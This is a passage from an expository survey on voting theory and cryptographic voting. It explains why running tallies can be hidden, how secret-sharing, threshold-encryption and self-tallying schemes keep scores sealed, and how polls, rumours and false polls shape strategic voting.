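Besides helping voters coordinate on a candidate, a tally can give them information about the decision itself. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies votes on two options where the better choice depends on a fact that nobody observes directly. One example is a restrictive COVID-19 policy, which some people want only if the risk is high. Each person has a private indication of the risk. If the risk is high, 90 per cent of people get an indication that it is high, but 60 per cent get the same indication even if the risk is low.

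Suppose 100 people all want the policy only if the risk is high, and each votes according to her own indication of the risk. The policy will probably pass either way, with about 90 votes if the risk is high and about 60 if it is low. A result of 60 to 40 in favour is therefore evidence that the risk is low, and so evidence against the policy. If the organiser publishes this count and then holds a binding second vote, people can recognise their mistake and reject the policy.

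Han and colleagues prove that, as the electorate grows, two-round voting almost always reaches the decision that a fully informed majority would make, provided no group of voters can gain much by changing their votes together. Some voters may always favour one option and others may always favour the other, but neither group can be a majority. In simulations with language models as voters, reasoning models reached the right decision more often with two rounds when the voters' private indications were biased.

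Strategic voters can in principle reach the same decision without a published count. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a single vote, and showed that sincere voting succeeds only when it is an equilibrium. A strategic voter's ballot matters only if the others tie, so she considers what a tie would imply about their information. But the known solutions require carefully calculated probabilities, or different behaviour from people with identical preferences. Publishing a first count spares voters most of that work, although they still need to know how reliable everyone's information is.

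### What a visible count costs

If the tally is visible throughout, the winner can depend on who responds first. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* gives an example with nine voters in which A, B and C each have three truthful votes and A wins ties.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | B, A, C |
| 3 | C, B, A |

If a C supporter moves first, she votes for B, and B wins. If one of the two voters who rank B, C, A moves first, C eventually wins. C is the Condorcet winner and has the highest total utility, so a C supporter who reacts quickly makes the result worse for herself and the group. If the count is hidden until the end, early and late voters get the same information from the organiser. Voters in the French territories that voted after the television announcement had information that mainland voters did not.

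Hiding the running count also reduces the pressure to conform. If people vote for whichever option is ahead, the result no longer combines many separate judgements. This matters especially in the COVID-19 example, where a result of 60 to 40 is informative only if people voted according to their own information. A two-round vote therefore works best when nobody sees a running count during the first round. Publishing the count once, between the rounds, also gives all voters the same information before the binding vote.

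Visible scores can make the final result a poor record of support. When all three C supporters in the seventeen-voter example abandon their favourite, the count becomes 7, 10, 0. Anyone who sees only that result may conclude that nobody wants C. A small party or a new proposal may need a truthful count to show that it has supporters worth winning over next time.

But the truthful plurality count of 7, 7, 3 also doesn't show C's broad appeal, because it records only first choices. An organiser who keeps the scores secret can make up for some of the lost coordination by choosing a different rule. With truthful ballots from the same seventeen people, Borda, veto and Copeland all elect C without any revision.

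## How to keep scores secret until voting ends

Designers of electronic voting systems call a vote fair if nobody can learn intermediate results, but their definitions differ on how long those results must stay hidden. In *BVOT* (2020), a protocol for small meetings, fairness means that no voter can learn a complete or partial tally before casting her ballot. *BBB-Voting* (Venugopalan, Homoliak and colleagues, 2020) requires that nobody can learn a partial tally before voting ends. If people can revise their ballots, as in iterative voting, only the stricter definition is enough, because someone who has already voted could still see a tally and change their vote.

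Fairness is different from anonymity, which means that nobody can trace a ballot to the voter. If an organiser pins unsigned ballots to a wall as they arrive, the vote is anonymous but not fair, because everyone can keep count. If people hand in signed ballots in sealed envelopes that the organiser opens only at the end, the vote is fair but not anonymous. Dery and colleagues aim for both, and also keep the final scores secret.

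### Counting ballots that nobody can read

In the method, several independent talliers count the ballots together, but none of them can read any individual ballot. Suppose there are three talliers and three voters, Ruth, Sam and Tom, who vote under plurality on candidates A and B. Each voter first writes their ballot as a list of points for A and B. Ruth and Tom write (1, 0) to vote for A, and Sam writes (0, 1) to vote for B.

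The voter's device then splits each number into shares, one for each tallier, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To hide a number $x$ from three talliers, it picks a random number $r$ and calculates

$$g(t) = x + rt \pmod p$$

for $t = 1$, 2 and 3. The last part means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by $p$, a prime number larger than any possible score. The example uses 11. If Ruth's device picks $r = 4$ to hide her 1 for A, it sends 5 to tallier 1, 9 to tallier 2 and 2 to tallier 3, since 13 leaves a remainder of 2.

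A single share reveals nothing about the hidden number. Tallier 1's share of 5 would also fit a hidden 0 with $r = 5$, and every value of $r$ is equally likely. Two shares are enough to recover the number, because two points determine a straight line. Talliers 1 and 2 could see that their shares rise by 4, from 5 to 9, and subtract 4 from 5 to get the hidden 1. With more talliers, the devices can use curves instead of lines, so that recovering a number always takes at least half of the talliers.

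Each tallier then adds up the shares for each candidate.

| | Tallier 1 | Tallier 2 | Tallier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's 1 for A, r = 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Sam's 0 for A, r = 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Tom's 1 for A, r = 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| **Sum for A, modulo 11** | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Ruth's 0 for B, r = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Sam's 1 for B, r = 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Tom's 0 for B, r = 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| **Sum for B, modulo 11** | 6 | 0 | 5 |

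Adding lines produces another line, so the sums are shares of the candidates' scores. The sums for A lie on the line $2 + 3t$, which equals A's score of 2 at $t = 0$, and those for B lie on $1 + 5t$, which equals B's score of 1 at $t = 0$. No tallier can see either score, and tallier 1 holds a higher number for B than for A although A is ahead.

The talliers could now work out the scores by exchanging their sums, but they need to know only which score is higher. To compare scores, they use secure multiparty computation, a family of techniques for calculating with hidden numbers and revealing only the answer. The talliers break the comparison down into additions and multiplications. Each tallier can add shares alone, but the talliers must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. The comparison takes 15 rounds of messages and, for scores below 8,191, about 3,600 multiplications. It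 gives a yes or no answer. The talliers repeat it until they know the winner, and publish only the winner's name.

The talliers can also use multiplication to check ballots they cannot read. Without a check, Sam could submit (0, 3) and make B win. For each entry $w$ of a plurality ballot, they calculate $w(w-1)$, which is zero only if $w$ is 0 or 1. Sam's 3 would give 6 and expose him. They also check that the entries add up to 1. Dery and colleagues say that a voter can abstain in secret by submitting only zeros, but that ballot would fail the second check unless the organiser also accepts a total of zero.

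### What the talliers could still do

Secrecy depends on an honest majority of talliers. Two talliers out of three, or three out of five, could together recover every ballot and every score, even while people are still voting. A majority is enough with the shares that Dery and colleagues describe, although their introduction says that recovering the ballots would take all the talliers. An organiser therefore needs talliers who are unlikely to collude, which rules out three servers controlled by one administrator.

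The method also depends on talliers following the instructions. If one of them used a false sum, the wrong candidate might win, and voters could not detect this from anything published. Dery and colleagues recommend running certified software on tamper-proof machines. They add that other protocols can withstand cheating talliers but are slower and more complex.

In the basic version, the talliers see the result of each comparison, so they can learn the order of the candidates. This leak is serious if it happens before voting ends, because under plurality the order was almost as useful as the totals to the networks that Holliday and colleagues trained. Dery and colleagues say the calculation could be modified to hide the order from the talliers too, but do not describe the modification.

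The computation is fast enough to be practical. One comparison took 2.83 milliseconds with three talliers and small scores, and 15 milliseconds with nine talliers and scores of up to about two billion. Finding the winner among ten candidates takes nine comparisons, or less than 0.14 seconds even in the slower case. However, the tests ran on Amazon servers in Virginia with a fast connection. If the talliers were far apart and each round of messages took 50 milliseconds, a comparison would take about three-quarters of a second. Checking the ballots takes longer. Dery and colleagues extrapolate from other researchers' measurements to estimate that checking a million Borda ballots with ten candidates and nine talliers would take just under four minutes.

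Other limits matter more in practice. If a tallier breaks down, people may have to vote again. With three talliers, the other two could still recover the scores outright, but they could not do the secret comparison, because multiplying two numbers hidden on straight lines produces a curve that takes three points to determine. The method covers only rules that add up points, so it cannot count a Copeland or maximin vote. It also ignores any second ballot from the same person, so an organiser of iterative voting would have to run each round as a separate vote. Naming each round's winner would still allow safe manipulations.

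### Simpler ways to seal a count

An organiser can leave the ballots with one trusted office until voting ends. In commit-and-reveal, voters publish their votes in sealed form and open them after the deadline. With threshold encryption, several people hold parts of the key that opens the ballots. Self-tallying schemes have no vote counters, because the voters' ballots combine to give the result.

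| Method | Who could see scores early | If someone refuses to cooperate | How people can check the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted office | The office | There is no result | Observers and a recount |
| Commit-and-reveal | Nobody before the deadline, then everybody as votes open | That voter's ballot stays sealed | Anyone can check the opened votes and add them up |
| Threshold encryption | Enough key holders acting together | There is no result if too few release their parts | Anyone can recount if the organiser publishes the opened ballots |
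| Self-tallying | The last voter | There is no result until the others repair their ballots | Anyone can calculate the result |
| Secret comparison, as in Dery and colleagues | At least half of the talliers | The talliers may be unable to finish | Voters have to trust the talliers |

Votes can be totalled without a single office reading individual ballots. *Kite* (Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting system for DAOs (token-based organisations) that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted votes together without decrypting them. An authority then decrypts only the final totals. Because the authority could also decrypt the totals early, Nazirkhanova and colleagues recommend splitting its key among several people. *Privocracy* (2026) achieves a similar result with Shamir shares, from which the counters recover the weighted total but no individual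 vote. Either design is simpler than secret comparison if the organiser plans to publish the final scores anyway.

### Votes that people seal and open themselves

In a typical commit-and-reveal vote, each voter's device publishes a code computed from the vote and a long random number. Nobody can work out the vote from the code, and the voter cannot later find a different vote that matches it. After the deadline, the voter publishes the vote and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code.

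No interim tally exists before the deadline, but one appears as people open their votes afterwards. By then nobody can change a vote, though a voter can still decide not to open hers. Suppose one of the seventeen voters in the earlier example ranks the candidates C, B, A and has committed to B as a compromise. The other sixteen open their votes first, giving A 1, B 7 and C 8. If she opens hers, B ties with C at 8 and wins the tie-break, but if she keeps it sealed, her first choice, C, wins.

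Beccuti and Schneider (2026) point out in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* that the organiser therefore needs a rule for missing votes. Treating them as abstentions allows this tactic, but cancelling the whole vote would let one person block the result. Requiring a deposit discourages people from withholding votes, though it also punishes those who forget to come back.

### Ballots that open together

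With threshold encryption, voters do not have to come back to reveal their votes, because other people hold the key. The best-known example is shielded voting on Snapshot, a platform where many DAOs vote. *Shutter Network*, by Dziembowski, Faust and Luhn, describes the protocol behind shielded voting, which has run in production since October 2022.

The key holders, known as keypers, jointly create a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a ballot. The matching master secret $s$ exists only as Shamir shares, with keyper $j$ holding $s_j$. For voting period $i$, everyone can calculate a public value $H(i)$. When voting ends, each keyper multiplies that value by her share and sends the result to the others. Any sufficiently large group of $k$ keypers can then combine these pieces, using the same weights $\lambda_j$ that would recover the secret itself:

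$$\lambda_1 s_1 H(i) + \dots + \lambda_k s_k H(i) = s\,H(i)$$

The result is a key that opens all the ballots from that period and none from any other. The multiplication takes place on an elliptic curve, where nobody can feasibly reverse it, so the pieces do not reveal the shares or the master secret. The keypers can also detect a false piece by checking it against public values. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) describes a related scheme in which anyone can make such a check.

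Requiring more pieces to open the ballots makes it harder for keypers to open them early but easier for them to block the result by withholding their pieces. With 21 keypers and a threshold of seven pieces, seven keypers could open the ballots early, and it would take 15 to block the result. Raising the threshold to 15 would reverse those numbers. Shutter's public test in 2021 had 21 keypers and a threshold of seven, but Shutter ran all of the keypers itself, so they offered no real protection against early opening. On two occasions, some of them also ran out of money for transaction fees. *SCP 112*, a proposal to adopt shielded voting at the ShapeShift DAO, repeats Shutter's warnings that decryption might fail and that the first keypers would not be independent.

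A person who cannot read a powerful holder's sealed ballot might also copy it, and so vote the same way without knowing what the vote is. Dziembowski and colleagues recommend putting the voter's identifier inside the encrypted ballot so that nobody else can use a copy. The encryption must also prevent people from altering a sealed ballot in a controlled way, for example by swapping in their own identifier. Shutter's first version failed to prevent this because of a programming error, which outside researchers found.

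The length of an encrypted ballot can also reveal information about the vote. If approving five candidates takes up more space than approving one, observers can tell the ballots apart without decrypting them. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) avoids this by padding every ballot to the same size.

Organisers must also close every other way of voting before they open the ballots. *On-chain Shutter w/ Governor Alpha or Bravo*, a design note for a widely used type of voting software, explains that the software must receive the decrypted votes before its official voting period ends. Someone could therefore read the result and cast a late vote unless the organiser disables ordinary unencrypted voting. The note adds that, under one way of confirming the result, colluding keypers could suppress votes but not forge them.

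### What shielded voting leaves visible

During a shielded vote on Snapshot, people can see who has voted but not their choices or the interim scores. After voting ends, the platform publishes each vote with the voter's account address, as The Block's *Snapshot to let DAOs hide votes with threshold encryption* reported. In October 2025, Shutter Network's *Permanent Shielded Voting is Coming to Snapshot* announced a version that would keep individual votes private permanently. It would combine homomorphic encryption with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a voter prove that an encrypted ballot is valid without revealing what it contains.

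DAO members have disagreed about whether to hide the running count by default. Arbitrum DAO's *Should the DAO Default to using Shielded Voting for Snapshot Votes?* records a non-binding poll in August 2024. Voters holding 42.6 per cent of the votes cast opposed the change, 36.7 per cent wanted shielding for elections only and 20 per cent wanted it for all Snapshot votes. "Against" came first, although a majority favoured at least some shielding. One listed objection was that shielding would stop smaller delegates from influencing others by voting early.

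Another objection, from Nazirkhanova and colleagues, is that people may not bother to vote if they cannot tell whether their vote might decide the result. They suggest occasionally publishing an interim tally with random errors added, which would give up some privacy. In the local-dominance model, however, such errors could increase strategic voting.

### The last voter in a self-tallying scheme

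Small committees may not want to rely on counters or key holders. McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy*, built a self-tallying system that runs on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter. It needs no trusted authority to calculate the result or protect voters' privacy. BBB-Voting extends the approach from two options to any number.

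Each voter hides their vote behind a mask, and the masks cancel out once every ballot is in. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom choose the secret numbers 2, 3 and 5. To compute a mask, each voter adds the numbers of the people earlier in the list, subtracts those of the people later in it, and multiplies the result by their own number.

| | Own number | Earlier minus later | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −16 |
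| Sam | 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 | −9 |
| Tom | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 25 |

The masks always add up to zero because each pair of voters contributes the same product once with a plus sign and once with a minus. In the real protocol these numbers are exponents, so each voter can work out their own mask from published values without learning anyone else's secret number.

If Tom votes last, he already knows his mask is 25, so he can combine it with Ruth's and Sam's ballots and read their total before he votes. Among the seventeen voters, a C supporter in his position would see that the other sixteen had cast 7 votes for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, and would know that a vote for B decides the election. She would have all the information a visible interim tally provides, while everybody else voted without it.

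*A Blockchain-based Self-tallying Voting Scheme in Decentralized IoT* (2019) separates this "adaptive" problem from an "abortive" one, in which somebody quits without voting. The remaining masks do not cancel, so nobody can calculate the result. The last voter could quit on purpose if she dislikes the scores she sees. In BBB-Voting, a person who registers and then fails to vote loses a deposit. The others can still calculate the result by removing the parts of their masks that they share with her, but all of them have to take part.

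To stop the last voter from seeing the count early, an authority can join as an extra voter and publish a dummy ballot after the deadline. Until then, nobody can calculate the total because the authority's mask is missing. But if the authority gave its secret to the last voter, she could still see the count early. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (2023) argues that relying on a trusted voter partly defeats the purpose of self-tallying. It replaces that voter with a channel that releases all the ballots at the same time, once nobody can cast another.

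### What the final result gives away

Even if nobody sees a score before voting ends, the final result can reveal how individuals voted. When everyone votes the same way, a published count reveals every vote. When a committee of three splits 2 to 1, the member who lost knows how both of the others voted. If there were more than two options and a fixed order broke ties, publishing only the winner's name would tell that member less, because the winner could have received both of the other votes or only one.

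Published totals reveal much more about how individuals voted when votes have unequal weights. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a voter whose vote has a weight of 1.2 while everybody else's has a weight of 1. The total that ends in .2 must include her vote. In many DAOs, token balances run to 18 decimal places, so often only one combination of votes adds up to the published result.

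A vote's result can reveal how large holders voted even when all the weights are whole numbers. Suppose four people's votes have weights of 50, 20, 7 and 4, and the result is 57 for a proposal and 24 against. Only 50 and 7 add up to 57, so anyone who knows the weights can work out how each person voted.

| Deduction | Left to explain, for | Left to explain, against |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 cannot fit into 24, so it was for | 7 | 24 |
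| The 20 cannot fit into 7, so it was against | 7 | 4 |
| The 7 cannot fit into 4, so it was for | 0 | 4 |
| The 4 must have been against | 0 | 0 |

Breckenridge and colleagues combined this kind of deduction with a search for matching sums, which is practical for up to about 45 voters. They tested it on 3,844 past proposals from 31 DAOs, treating the ballots as secret, and checked their answers against the public records. They recovered a significant share of individual votes from the totals alone.

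This matters when the same group votes again, because everybody knows from the vote above which side each person took. If a related proposal comes up next month, they can rule out many combinations of ballots before anyone votes, even if the organiser hides the new interim tally completely. Someone who buys votes can also check who voted as agreed, and pay only those people.

Publishing only the winner would prevent most of these deductions, but Breckenridge and colleagues consider the margin and turnout essential for public trust. They propose adding random errors to the published totals while always naming the true winner. They measure the benefit by the smallest total bribe that would secure a chosen result with a given probability. This minimum bribe rose about fourfold on average in votes where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the outcome. Where one or two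 large holders could decide the result, no way of publishing it helped much, because a briber needed to bribe only them.

### A plan to conceal ballots on Cardano

Beccuti and Schneider of the Cardano Foundation outlined a plan in October 2026 to hide interim results on the Cardano blockchain. Cardano's token holders delegate their votes to representatives, who vote on proposals. Everyone can currently see how the representatives vote, and representatives can change their votes until a proposal is ratified, so Cardano already has a form of iterative voting with every score visible.

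Under the plan, representatives would submit concealed ballots during a fixed period and could revise them until it ended. People could see who had voted and how much weight each vote carried, but not how anyone had voted. Beccuti and Schneider suggest concealing the ballots with either commit-and-reveal or threshold encryption. With threshold encryption, each representative would also submit a proof that the ballot was valid, and the key holders would have to show that they had decrypted it correctly.

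Hiding the running count would also support the pay scheme that is the main subject of their paper. The scheme pays representatives only if they are on a large enough winning side, to encourage them to study proposals and vote for the option they believe is right. If they could see the count, they could collect the reward by joining whichever side was ahead.

After voting closed, the ballots and the representatives' reasons would become public, so that token holders could judge their representatives' records before the next vote. Beccuti and Schneider have not yet tested the design, and they suggest starting with a voluntary round alongside the official one.

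## What polls, rumours and prior beliefs give back to voters

Voters who cannot see interim scores still form opinions about who can win from the last election, polls and conversations with friends. Under plurality, this is often enough for a supporter of a weak candidate to vote for someone else, because she needs only a rough idea of which two candidates might tie for first place.

### Odds without a count

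A ballot is pivotal when it can change the winner, which requires the leading candidates to be level or one vote apart. Let $p_{xy}$ be the chance, in a voter's opinion, that $x$ and $y$ are in such a close race for first place, and let $u_x$ be her utility if $x$ wins. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, describe voters who combine these two things. Under plurality, a voter gives each candidate the rating

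$$R_x = \sum_{y \neq x} p_{xy}\,(u_x - u_y)$$

and votes for the candidate with the highest one.

Take a C supporter who values C at 10, B at 6 and A at 0. Comparing her ratings for B and C shows that B is the better vote if

$$6\,p_{AB} > 10\,p_{AC} + 8\,p_{BC}$$

If C is as likely to be in a close race with A as with B, she should switch once a close race between A and B is more than three times as likely as either of those. Only the ratios matter, so the rule applies to a committee and also to a national election, even if all three close races are a million times less likely there.

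Prior beliefs alone can push her past that threshold. Suppose she is one of seventeen voters and the organiser publishes nothing, but she remembers that A and B each got 7/17 of the vote last year and C got 3/17. She expects each of the other sixteen people to vote for A, B or C with those probabilities. There is then about a 20 per cent chance that a vote for B would make or break a tie with A, and only a 3 per cent chance that a vote for C would. If ties are broken at random, voting for B raises her expected utility by 0.57 compared with staying at home, and voting for C raises it by 0.22. Switching to B is therefore better in expectation, but it isn't a safe manipulation because it could still backfire.

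Shared expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Myerson and Weber call a result a voting equilibrium if it justifies the beliefs that led people to vote that way. In equilibrium, if one candidate finishes behind another, voters must have thought close races involving the lower candidate much less likely than those involving the higher one. At least one equilibrium always exists, and the example with seventeen voters has several.

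| Everyone expects a race between | Who gives up their favourite | Count (A, B, C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Three C supporters vote for B | 7, 10, 0 | B |
| A and C | Seven B supporters vote for C | 7, 0, 10 | C |
| B and C | Seven A supporters vote for C | 0, 7, 10 | C |

If an organiser hides every score, which of these outcomes occurs depends on last year's result, or on who first persuades voters that a candidate cannot win.

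Real elections rarely wipe out the third candidate as these do. In Myatt's (2007) model, only some voters desert a trailing candidate. How many do so depends on the candidates' true popularity, how strongly people prefer one to another, and how precise their sources of information are.

### When beliefs alone favour a truthful ballot

Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, ask when a voter who has only prior beliefs does best by voting truthfully, if she expects everyone else to do so. They require the truthful ballot to maximise her expected utility for any utilities that fit her ranking of the candidates. If she thinks all rankings are equally likely, many voting rules meet this requirement. But for almost all other beliefs that treat voters' rankings as independent, only a dictatorship does. The uninformed participants in Tyszler and Schram's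 experiment were in the first situation, with all rankings equally likely.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a voter who has studied the candidates may think that others have reached similar conclusions. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, prove that under plurality, truthful voting is optimal for a voter who thinks her favourite is at least as likely as any other candidate to do well. The rating formula explains why, since the close races she considers most likely involve her favourite.

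Borda can reward insincere voting under similar beliefs. A voter who ranks A, B, C and expects others to rank the candidates roughly as she does will see B as A's main rival. Submitting A, C, B takes a point from B and makes A more likely to win. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with three candidates, this incentive exists for two or more voters if others' rankings are noisy copies of a common one. Every other positional scoring rule except plurality has the same weakness in a large enough electorate, unless the rankings are almost pure noise. Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, add that no efficient rule other than dictatorship makes truthful voting optimal under all positively correlated beliefs.

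With a secret count, Borda is immune to safe manipulation but not to manipulation by a voter who will risk a worse result for a likely better one. Plurality does better, but its guarantee covers only voters who think the candidates are equally likely to do well. That excludes the people most likely to vote strategically, such as a C supporter whose party came a distant third last time. The guarantee is most useful when the candidates are new and voters have no past results to judge them by.

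### What a poll of 400 people restores

A larger version of the example has 17,000 voters, with 7,000 supporters each for A and B and 3,000 for C. The official count is secret, but a pollster questions 400 voters chosen at random. On average the poll gives A and B 41.2 per cent each and C 17.6 per cent.

If candidates $x$ and $y$ have shares $s_x$ and $s_y$, and the pollster questions $n$ people, the standard error of the gap between them is

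$$\sqrt{\frac{s_x + s_y - (s_x - s_y)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the gap between B and C is about 3.6 points. The gap itself is 23.5 points, more than six times as large, so voters learn that C is out of the race. For the gap between A and B, the standard error is about 4.5 points, or 770 votes in the full electorate, so nobody learns which of them leads.

| People polled | Gap between B and C, in standard errors | Standard error of the gap between A and B |
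|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 | 12.8 points |
| 100 | 3.2 | 9.1 points |
| 400 | 6.4 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 2.9 points |

Establishing the two facts takes very different sample sizes. A poll of fewer than 90 people is enough to put C three standard errors behind B. If A were one point ahead of B, a pollster would have to question about 11,200 of the 17,000 voters for that lead to reach even two standard errors.

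Plurality voters mainly need to know which two candidates lead, and a poll can usually show them. The C supporter with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for C, B and A switches to B if a close race between A and B is more than three times as likely as one involving C. If sampling error follows a bell curve, the poll of 400 makes a close race between A and B hundreds of millions of times as likely. Polls also go wrong because people refuse to answer or change their minds, but even if that doubled the standard errors, the ratio would still be above 100. If all 3,000 C supporters reason this way, B wins by 10,000 votes to 7,000, and hiding the interim scores has not prevented strategic voting.

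Knowing which of the top two candidates is ahead matters more under approval voting. A voter who ranks B, C, A and follows the Leader Rule approves both B and C if A leads with B second, but only B if their positions are reversed. A poll this small is not enough for her to choose between these ballots, or for a large token holder to learn, a minute before the deadline, exactly how many votes would decide the result. Both therefore lose useful information when the count is secret.

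### Friends, colleagues and hearsay

If nobody publishes a poll, a voter can conduct a small one herself. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) study people who observe a sample of others' actions, assume it represents the whole population and respond optimally. They apply the idea to voting. Small samples can mislead voters. If a C supporter asks ten random people among the 17,000, C has about a one in five chance of being at least level with B in her sample.

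*Betting on the Underdog*, an experimental study, points out that pollsters usually survey a whole country, although seats depend on results in each district. Voters are then likely to rely on the people they know, who often share their views and so are not a random sample.

Tsang and Larson (2016), in *The Echo Chamber*, simulated what follows. They gave 169 voters and three or four candidates random positions on a line from 0 to 100, and each voter saw only the current ballots of her own contacts. If $s_x$ of her $k$ contacts vote for $x$ and there are $m$ candidates, she assumes that everybody else votes for $x$ with probability

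$$\frac{s_x + 1}{k + m}$$

The added 1 keeps the voter from ruling out any candidate. She then works out how likely each tie is and uses a version of Myerson and Weber's rating to decide how to vote.

A voter who supports C has eight contacts, of whom three vote for A, four for B and one for C. She estimates support at 36 per cent for A, 45 per cent for B and 18 per cent for C, and concludes that the race is between A and B. If instead five of her contacts vote for C, two for B and one for A, she estimates C's support at 55 per cent and sees no reason to change her vote.

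With four candidates, about 27 per cent of voters ended with a strategic ballot when contacts were random, and about 24 per cent when a few people had very many contacts. The share rose as people had more contacts and then levelled off, at a lower level if they mostly knew people with similar positions. Having like-minded contacts thus had an effect similar to partly hiding the scores. Strategic voting improved the average result in these simulations, but less so when voters clustered with like-minded people. Tsang and Larson suggest that echo chambers may help to explain why surveys find few strategic voters. However, their simulated voters never allow for the fact that their contacts tend to share their views, as someone at a rally for their own candidate surely would.

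Voters can also combine a poll with what they hear afterwards. In *Poll-Confident Voters in Iterative Voting* (Wilczynski, 2019), all voters start by believing the same poll. When a voter sees a contact switch from C to B, she moves one vote from C to B in her estimate. A voter with no contacts changes her ballot at most once, because she gets no further news. If everyone can see everyone else, the model becomes iterative voting with a public tally. Elections where the tally is hidden but voters talk to each other fall somewhere between these two cases.

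Wilczynski simulated 10,000 elections with 100 voters and ten candidates. In most of them, voters eventually stopped changing their ballots, and the Condorcet winner won slightly more often when people saw more of one another's ballots. Announcing a new poll each time voting settled improved the results further. But repeated polls can keep voters changing their ballots forever, as in an example with four voters who can't see one another's ballots.

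Both models assume that people see their friends' real ballots. Hearsay is less reliable because a voter cannot tell how many people a rumour began with, and five friends may be repeating a story from a single source. But the poll calculation suggests that a rumour can help a C supporter without being very accurate, as long as it correctly identifies the top two candidates.

### How a pollster can exploit the missing count

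Voters who cannot see an official count cannot check a poll against it. In the next table, the seventeen voters believe whatever scores a pollster announces, and each may then change her ballot once without seeing what the others do. Ties break in the order A, B, C.

| Announced scores (A, B, C) | Who moves | Real final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 3 (the truth) | Three C supporters to B | 7, 10, 0 | B |
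| 8, 6, 3 | Nobody | 7, 7, 3 | A |
| 5, 6, 6 | Seven A supporters to C | 0, 7, 10 | C |

The pollster can get any of the three candidates elected. If the pollster shifts one vote in the announced results, C supporters will believe they cannot stop A. If the pollster shifts three, A supporters will believe that A is beaten and only C can stop B.

*Do We Care About Poll Manipulation in Political Elections?* (Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, 2024) applies this model to large plurality elections. Deciding whether any false poll would elect a chosen candidate is NP-complete, but in practice a simple strategy nearly always works. The pollster announces a close race between the chosen candidate and an unpopular rival, with the rival slightly ahead. Everyone who prefers the chosen candidate to the rival then votes for the chosen candidate. Those who prefer the rival see the rival already winning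 and don't change their votes, so their votes remain split.

The trick requires a rival whom a random voter has at least a 50 per cent chance of ranking below the chosen candidate. When there are five candidates, it succeeds at least 82 per cent of the time with 50 voters and at least 99 per cent of the time with 100.

Lies of that size might be easy to spot, so Mousseau and colleagues also limit how many votes the pollster may shift. If the limit is small compared with the square root of the number of voters, the pollster's chance of changing the winner falls towards zero as the electorate grows, because the leaders are rarely that close. The one-vote lie in the table works only because A and B are tied. If the limit is large compared with the expected gaps between candidates, the pollster becomes almost certain to succeed. Mousseau and colleagues apply this result to any limit that is a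 large enough fixed share of the electorate, but their formal condition holds only if the candidates' expected shares are practically equal.

Pollsters have less room to lie when voters can see how their contacts vote. Wilczynski requires a false poll to give each candidate at least as many votes as any voter can see among her own contacts, since otherwise she would notice the lie. When voters had very few contacts, false polls at least doubled how often the pollster's candidate won. The advantage shrank as voters saw more ballots, and vanished when everyone saw every ballot. An honest public tally would also limit how far a pollster could lie, so an organiser who hides it makes false polls more powerful.

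Baumeister, Selker and Wilczynski (2020), in *Manipulation of Opinion Polls to Influence Iterative Elections*, extend the analysis to veto and to pollsters who only want to block a candidate. Electing a chosen candidate and blocking one are both NP-hard under plurality and veto, even when the network of contacts has no loops. In simulations with up to 50 voters and five candidates, pollsters succeeded more often at blocking a candidate than at electing one, and more often under veto than under plurality. An organiser might choose veto because it resists safe manipulation by voters who know only the winner, and end up more exposed to a dishonest pollster.

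One of their examples shows how this happens. Six people vote under veto, and the true counts for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 3 vetoes, so A wins. The single veto against B comes from a voter who ranks the candidates C, A, D, B. The pollster instead announces counts of 0, 3, 1 and 2. The voter now believes that B will lose even without her veto, so she moves it to A in the hope of electing C. This leaves B, her least preferred candidate, with no vetoes, and B wins.

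Someone who controls which voters hear the news first might also influence the result, since the order in which voters move can decide the winner. *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections* (Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and four candidates in which each candidate wins under some order. Checking whether a candidate wins under every order is fast, but checking whether she wins under at least one is NP-complete. The order usually has a limited effect. In simulated elections with 5 to 15 voters where at least one voter wanted to move, the average number of possible winners was below 1.6.

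All of this work favours the pollster by assuming that voters completely believe a single poll and that the pollster knows, or can estimate well, how everyone ranks the candidates. Competing polls would make large lies harder to sustain.

### Laws on polls and early results

Many countries restrict what people may publish shortly before or during a vote.

| Country | What the law bans |
|---|---|
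| Italy | New polls in the last 15 days |
| Taiwan | Polls in the last 10 days |
| South Korea | Polls in the last 6 days |
| Spain | Polls in the last 5 days |
| France | Polls from the day before the vote |
| United Kingdom | Exit polls until voting closes |

Courts have not always accepted poll bans. In 1998, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban covering roughly the last three days of a campaign. Hungary's constitutional court rejected a ban in 2007, and Slovenia's did so in 2011. In Spain, publishers avoid the ban by releasing polls abroad.

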